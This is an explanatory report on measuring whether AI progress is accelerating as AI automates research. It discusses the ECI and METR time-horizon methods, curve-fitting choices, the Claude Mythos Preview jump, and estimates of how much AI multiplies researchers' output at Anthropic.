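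*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research and economic loops in a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on the authors' judgement and not on statistical estimation, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself. The odds are about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

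Companies have to build factories, data centres and power supplies before extra money becomes extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also say the economy may not grow fast enough to keep funding larger investments in AI research.

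## Has AI progress sped up, and does the answer depend on the yardstick?

If AI research has passed the threshold, AI capability should be rising faster and faster. One way to check is to plot capability over time and look for a bend. Two public measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon, cover enough years for this, and both show faster progress since 2024. But the size of the bend, and sometimes whether there is one, depends on how researchers turn test results into a number.

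### How the ECI is built

Most benchmarks are useful only briefly. Epoch AI notes that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method that Epoch AI uses to join many benchmarks into one long scale. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as

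score = σ(s · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is a slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark scores 73% and a model two units above it scores 88%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, one unit is enough for 88%, so the test separates similar models more sharply.

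Nobody can observe C, D or s directly. A computer adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the 1,324 real scores, which come from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared, because other models were tested on both.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every C and every D leaves all predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

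The ECI can keep measuring progress as long as people keep writing harder benchmarks, but it is least reliable at the top of its scale. When almost every model scores near zero on a new test, the scores aren't enough to estimate how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

### How METR estimates time horizons

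METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human. It pays specialists, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The current suite has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of these tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

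METR then runs each AI model about six times on every task and fits a curve:

log(p/(1 − p)) = u − v · log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the human time in minutes, u reflects the model's ability and v is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is 0, so log₂(t) = u/v. With invented values of 6 for u and 1 for v, the 50% time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At an 80% chance the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes.

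A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may consistently complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

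*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Later estimates support a faster recent pace. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) puts it at 4.3 months, with a range of 3.7 to 5.1.

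This measure has largely run out of hard tasks. The longest task in the suite takes a person about 30 hours, and METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When it released the suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Even below 16 hours, estimates can depend heavily on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite were in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise the estimate noticeably. METR (2026) warned in January that its estimates could be off by about a factor of two in either direction, and by more for the newest models. METR's public series ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI for the benchmark trend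 in its November assessment of the company.

Statistical choices can also change the measured trend. In March 2026 METR (2026) explained that a curve-fitting mistake had lowered its 50% horizon estimates for weak models and raised them for strong ones. The mistake, since corrected, had made growth look somewhat faster than it was.

### One series, three verdicts

Time horizons follow a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, but curve steeply upwards when plotted in hours on a linear scale. The table makes the same comparison for a hypothetical index that rises by 10 points a year.

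| Year | Index | Doubles every 10 points | Logarithm of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 110 | 2 | 4.70 |
| 2 | 120 | 4 | 4.79 |
| 3 | 130 | 8 | 4.87 |
| 4 | 140 | 16 | 4.94 |

Progress is steady in the first series, explosive in the second and slowing in the third, although all three put the models in the same order. In general, suppose that C(t) is an index and g is any function that rises with C. The curvature of the new series is

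g′(C) · C″ + g″(C) · (C′)²

If the original series is straight, C″ is 0 and the bend comes entirely from g. Someone could also choose a g that removes a bend. Ranking the models cannot show which scale is right, because every increasing function gives the same ranking.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that equal steps on the existing scales do not represent equal gains in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would have been a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was 1.3 doublings. Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in time horizons may be mostly a fact about people, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for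 them.

Even on a logarithmic scale, equal gains in time horizon are not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The size of a step on the ECI depends on the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%, but the scores don't prove that the two are equal. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling instead, and it fitted the data equally well. Lewis accepts that using another reasonable curve would change the details but not the broad picture.

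Some comparisons do not depend on the scale. If two groups of models pass through the same range of scores, the group that takes less time is faster on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. A sudden bend in the trend is also harder to attribute to the choice of scale than a gradual one, because the scale would need a kink at exactly the score where the bend occurs.

### Scales with a real unit

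Effective compute has a unit with a clear meaning, because a tenfold rise is worth as much as ten times the training compute with the old methods. Lewis accepts this as a proper scale for comparing algorithms, but adds that ten times the effective compute need not mean ten times the capability. For the research loop this is less of a problem, because r compares percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency with percentage growth in effort. (Prediction error, the basis of the measure called perplexity, also has a natural unit but an equally uncertain link to capability.)

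Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A straight trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) then means that effective compute is growing at a constant percentage rate, and an upward bend means that this rate has risen. To estimate how much compute corresponds to one ECI point, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. The first and second generations of Meta's LLaMA models imply that algorithmic efficiency grew about fivefold and fourfold a year, respectively, but the third implies twentyfold. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. When they instead used all models with known compute, they got about 3.5-fold a year.

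The same uncertainty affects the newest public ECI trend. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the 4.5 points per doubling used in the threshold calculation, 14 points a year is nearly ninefold annual growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimate works out at roughly 2.8 points per doubling, which implies more than thirtyfold growth. Either way, the logarithmic growth rate is 2.3 times as high as before if a point is worth the same amount of compute throughout, but that assumption fails if newer methods get more out of each extra unit of compute.

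Economic measures also have a real unit, money, and Lewis considers them the least bad summary of AI's overall progress. They can still show an acceleration when no company's growth has sped up. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company has accelerated.

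### Eight curves and four metrics

The most careful public test of whether progress has sped up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas, y is capability, t is time and the other letters are constants.

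| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with a possible break | The data determine whether and when the slope changes |
| Slow acceleration | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) |
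| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can nearly always match the past better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which resembles the hindcasts used to compare Wright's law with Moore's law. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its error on later models. It then added one observation at a time up to the present, refitting the curve and measuring the error again each time. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff.

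Companies that release models more often can seem to progress faster, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day. The main conclusions were the same for all four.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line through the data since 2023. Treating reasoning and non-reasoning models separately worked best across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves also forecast well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The split also had an advantage because researchers chose it already knowing that reasoning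 models had arrived.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single line fitted its data best. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on the test's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This pattern fits the narrow kind of acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues expected to come first, and it may not hold for messier work.

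### A new method or a feedback loop

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Labs trained them with much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and let them use more compute while answering. These changes came within a few months of each other, and Epoch AI does not try to separate their effects. Any of them could have sped up progress without AI doing any research.

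A change of method also explains the shape of the data. It would produce a jump when laboratories adopt it and a steeper line while they scale it up. A feedback loop would make the slope keep rising, but over a couple of years the rise can be very faint. In the worked example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^0.1, so if efficiency triples every year, the growth rate rises by only about a quarter in two years. A loop of that strength cannot explain a slope that at least doubled within months, but it could be present but undetected in the nearly straight line that followed.

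The timing is further evidence against a loop as the cause of the 2024 break. AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, so it seems unlikely to have doubled the pace of research the year before.

If the new method was the cause, the faster pace may not last. Reinforcement learning initially used a small share of training compute, so laboratories could increase it quickly. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to its earlier rate in 2026 or 2027, once this share had become large. Two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of seven would still leave time horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been. Of the four patterns, this would be a one-off jump, spread over two years.

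Longer forecasts depend heavily on which curve a researcher chooses. Moss fitted four kinds of growth to METR's data: steady exponential growth, two kinds that could speed up and one that levels off. All four fitted almost equally well. Steady growth would reach a time horizon of 125 years in about July 2032, but the quadratic curve, one of the two that could speed up, would reach it in December 2029. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at some date. The data barely changed Moss's initial range for that date, so they contained almost no information about whether such a date exists.

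### Did the tests change too?

Three of Epoch AI's measures agree, but Lewis suspects that they share a flaw. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. On average, they separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If the general scale shifted towards what reasoning models do best, measured progress would accelerate even if progress in other abilities stayed constant.

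METR's suite similarly joins two kinds of task. The shortest are single software actions, while most of the rest require many steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 98%, it gains only three percentage points on a one-step task, but its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 67%. A model that improves steadily could therefore gain score faster once it has mastered the short tasks. Lewis finds that progress in the total score speeds up close to the point where the short tasks end. WeirdML, which has no such join and separates models less sharply, shows no speed-up.

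Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be sharper, and the statistical model may have allowed for that correctly. The explanation shows only that the ECI, METR's data and the mathematics index confirm one another less strongly than they appear to, not that progress was steady. A good check would be to run old and new models on the same set of tasks, written before reasoning models existed and hard enough for both.

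### How soon an acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a real acceleration. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and added random noise. They then estimated capability from the scores alone, fitted a line with one break to the leading models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope rose by more than a set factor.

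With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all models accelerated. Larger accelerations made surprisingly little difference to detection time. Noise had a far larger effect. Raising it from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

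This speed came with frequent false alarms. On average, the method reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught all of them, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, not as proof of an acceleration.

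On real data, the method found a break in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 units a year after it. That is 1.95 times as fast, just under the threshold of 2. The break came several months before the first reasoning models were released, though its date is an estimate. The simulations also assume that benchmarks do not change when the models do, so they cannot rule out Lewis's explanation.

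Time horizons are too noisy for such quick detection. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR's error ranges did not clearly separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model released 15 months later.

### The Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd estimated the gain on Anthropic's internal index at about six months of progress. Anthropic's calculation of how much the trend had steepened depended on where it put the break between the earlier and later slopes. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one with the break at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times with the break at Opus 4.6.

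A single model can have this effect because the latest slope covers such a short time. Suppose a trend rises 15 points a year, or 2.5 points in two months. If a new model gains 7.5 points in those two months, the latest slope is 45 points a year. If the company had released the same model four months later, it would have been exactly on the old line.

Todd considered several explanations. The result could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging behind on the ECI. Anthropic could also have trained an unusually large model, which would have brought gains forward at a pace it could not sustain. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Or AI might have begun to learn general skills for long tasks, such as planning and correcting errors, in which case time horizons could keep growing faster. Finally,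 there could have been a feedback loop, in which AI made Anthropic's researchers so much faster that the pace of progress tripled.

Todd found the first two most plausible but could not rule out the others. The main argument against a feedback loop was that the models available while Anthropic was developing Mythos Preview had not made researchers productive enough to triple the pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend. That would be expected if much of the jump came from Mythos Preview's size, though Anthropic may not have had time to use it in developing Opus 4.7.

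Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the public ECI, roughly on the existing trend. These estimates were converted from Anthropic's own figures, not based on separate tests, so they aren't independent evidence against the jump. But they compare the model with a trend that includes OpenAI's and Google's models. A model can be far ahead of its own company's trend and still be on the industry's trend, as would happen if the company were catching up with its competitors.

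Time horizons could not settle whether progress had sped up. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's suite. METR added an early version of the model in May, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Todd suggested watching whether the next one or two major models were also above the ECI trend, since a larger training run could more easily explain one such model than several.

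## How much research work does AI add?

A new training method can change a capability trend as easily as AI labour can, so researchers also try to measure the labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the research work a person gets done in a given time. With an uplift of 2, a researcher finishes two weeks' work in one. The rough estimate of 0.56 for the strength of the research loop used an uplift of 4, which came from the impressions of Anthropic's staff. Other methods mostly give lower figures.

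### Ten times faster at half the job

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 20 on writing code and 20 on choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the other work, the coding takes 2 hours and the researcher finishes the week's work in 22. The uplift is 40/22, or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the uplift would be only 2.

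In general, if AI speeds up a share w of the work by a factor g,

uplift = 1 / (1 − w + w/g)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies it to the company's own work, where human code review became a bottleneck once staff produced more code. If the researcher in the example had to spend 4 hours a week checking the AI's code, the uplift would fall to about 1.5.

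Further gains in coding would add little. Going from ten times as fast to a hundred times raises the uplift from 1.8 to just under 2, whereas making the other half of the job 1.5 times as fast would raise it to 2.6. There is some evidence that AI is getting better at the other half. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real work sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, acting as judge, could see how the session ended. It rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

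Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. A researcher with cheap code might instead test ten versions of an idea rather than think hard about which one to test. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, allows for this with the formula

uplift = (w · g^(σ−1) + 1 − w)^(1/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If σ is 0, extra code is useless without extra thinking, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the same tenfold speed-up on half the job gives an uplift of 2.3. As σ approaches 1, the uplift approaches √10, or about 3.2. An uplift below 2 is therefore certain only if the researcher keeps doing the two kinds of work in the same proportion.

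### Trials with developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers nevertheless believed AI was making them faster, by about 20% according to Kwa. A result in METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) may help explain the slowdown. When METR gave an AI agent some of the same tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

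The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, and AI has changed a lot since. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). In the table, uplift is the time a task took without AI divided by the time it took with AI.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
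|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR thinks these results probably understate the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

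A trial can miss most of the speed-up from AI if developers leave out even a few tasks. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no speed-up.

Working time has become harder to measure too. Developers often start an agent on one task and work on another while they wait, so the hours they report for each task no longer add up to a working day. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

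An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated a speed-up of only about 20%, even with assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect. But it could only reweight the tasks that developers had submitted, which did not include the ones they most wanted to do with AI.

METR is considering several changes to its trials. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Researchers could also set the tasks themselves, but the tasks would then be less like real work. Or they could randomly assign AI access by developer rather than by task. Developers could then no longer avoid the rule on individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

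### Counting code

Companies can measure output without asking anyone to give up AI. At Anthropic, output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. According to an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

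If engineers spent half their time on code and kept the same mix of work, even infinitely fast coding could at most double their output of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that they have changed the mix, the extra lines are worth less, or both. Kwa starts with the first possibility and treats all lines as equally valuable. The explanation of the eightfold rise then depends on the value of σ. The last column of the table shows the results of the same equations for a 45-fold rise.

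| σ | Speed-up in coding needed for 8× the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift at 8× | Uplift at 45× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

When output rises eightfold, the uplift barely depends on σ, partly because eightfold happens to be close to the point, about 7.4-fold, where the effects of σ almost cancel. At 45-fold they no longer cancel, and the possible uplifts range from less than 4 to more than 12. The 45-fold figure is therefore less informative about uplift than the eightfold one, even before adjusting for code quality.

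That allowance could be large. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a comparable task. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. With both corrections, Kwa's estimate of the uplift drops to between 1.8 and 2.1.

Kwa still settles on an uplift of about 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so wordier code is unlikely to explain most of the rise. The estimate also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush is less convinced, because if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value,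 the real increase in output is closer to 2.5-fold. The simplest version of Kwa's model would convert that to an uplift of about 1.6.

Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would almost certainly not have paid someone to do this for four years, so counting the fixes as four years of labour would exaggerate their value. Kwa gives smaller examples from METR, such as a web page for watching long-running agents.

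The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared software makers' coding activity with their releases. According to a September 2026 summary by MIT Sloan, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If the same relationship held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would mean only about 1.7 times as much finished work. Laboratories build different things from ordinary software firms, and 180% was the top of the range, so 1.7 is at best a rough guide. Still, much of the extra code clearly does not reach users.

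Counts of agents' working time have similar problems. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, the company would have seven times its human labour. But the same study calls human attention the bottleneck, because even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. OpenAI reports a comparable ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

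Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This removes the effect of staff changes, but it does not rule out that people adopt new tools when they have unusually heavy workloads.

### Asking the staff

Surveys can cover the whole job, including the parts that produce no code. Anthropic's uplift of 4 was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams. Anthropic asked them to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. This should exclude work they took on only because AI made it easier. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

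The main reason for doubt is that the developers in METR's first trial got the direction of the effect wrong, even though they had just done the tasks with and without AI. Anthropic's researchers have far more practice with far better tools, so their errors may be smaller. But they were comparing their output with what they imagined they would produce without AI, and many of them had not worked that way for months. One employee quoted by Anthropic had last written code about five months earlier.

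Wording can also lower the answers. In May 2026 METR criticised a different survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report as the main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Only 16 employees had answered. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "<50%", so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% had to choose the same option.

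METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found other features of the survey that could have made the model look less capable. The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 respondents at first chose an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of its own tests and because there was no sign of automated research after months of public use.

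METR recommended surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, letting respondents enter any percentage, and recording how long each had used the model. Those changes would remove much of the bias from wording, but respondents would still not know how productive they would have been without AI, which they need to know to estimate uplift.

The answer "four times" can also mean two different things. Kwa distinguishes serial uplift, in which everyone works four times as fast, from parallel uplift, which is like having four times as many researchers. With the λ of 0.6 used in earlier examples, four times as many researchers would make progress only about 2.3 times as fast.

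The need for experiment compute limits the effect of serial uplift too. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 · compute^0.45, where the exponents are guesses. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 4 makes research 2.1 times as fast, and Kwa's 2.8 makes it 1.8 times as fast. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a guess that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 5.

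### Work that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three figures that laboratories could publish regularly: the share of their AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. That share reached 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate which work AI had "led", meaning completed with only high-level human supervision.

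This share does not measure uplift. If AI leads 26% of all work and people lead the other 74%, the total is 1.35 times what people lead. But the true uplift could be higher, because AI also helps with much of that 74%, or lower, because some of the AI-led work may have been too unimportant for a person to do. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog objects more broadly to such measures because having AI changes what work a company does. A laboratory could raise the share simply by giving agents more routine jobs.

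A share defined by a threshold can also jump when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose raters scored AI's independence on each piece of work from 0 to 10 and counted work scoring 8 or more as AI-led. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the AI-led share would rise from 2% to 16% as the average score rose from 6 to 7, and to 50% as the average reached 8. Steady progress in independence could therefore produce a rise as steep as Anthropic's, so the steepness is weak evidence of acceleration.

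Using models as raters lets a company assess far more work than people could read. But the raters may share the blind spots of the models they rate, and switching to a newer rater could by itself change the measured trend. Anthropic could test for both problems by having people rate a random sample of the same work and having the August rater re-rate February's work. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor measures like these.

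### What else laboratories could record

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, some for safety and human oversight. They do not expect any one metric to be enough, but hope the metrics can make up for each other's weaknesses. Six of the metrics relate directly to how much work AI adds.

| Metric | What it could reveal | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
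| Capital share: compute as a percentage of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Larger experiments raise it too |
| Researchers' time use, recorded by software | Which tasks AI has taken over, and how much checking it needs | Hours do not show the value of the work |
| Division of compute between activities | How much goes on running AI workers | Agents can use compute on work of little value |
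| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI replaces people or helps some much more than others | A hiring freeze can look like automation |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result | Results depend on the tasks and on people's skill |
| Share of AI's work that later proves defective | How much of the extra output is usable | Some defects take a long time to appear |

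Capital share is among the easiest measures to calculate, since companies already know what they spend, but it can rise without AI doing any more of the work. In the 2024 figures reported for OpenAI, labour's share was 41% and capital's was 59%. If OpenAI doubled its research compute only to run larger experiments, capital's share would rise to 74%. The division of compute helps explain such a rise because it separates chips that run experiments from chips that run AI workers. If most of the new spending went to AI workers, automation would be the better explanation.

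Recording researchers' time would take more effort, because companies would need tracking software and a way to protect employees' privacy, but it would fill the largest gap in Kwa's calculation. At eightfold output, a σ of 0.5 implies that researchers now spend 17% of their time on code, while a σ of 2 implies 83%. A week of reliable time records, compared with a similar week from before AI, could rule out one of these values. The records would also show how many hours people spend reviewing AI's work, which the code counts and the 26% figure leave out.

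## How much of the acceleration at Anthropic is due to AI?

In the autumn of 2026, METR saw the kind of internal records that outside researchers usually lack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was the main reason. Readers can check part of the first conclusion but have to take most of the second on trust, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

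### Eleven weeks of access

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they learned when unreleased models became available to most employees. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

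METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It had sole control over its conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The public version leaves out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing them might not have settled the question, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

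Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety work. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### How much faster?

The main public measurement of the acceleration uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

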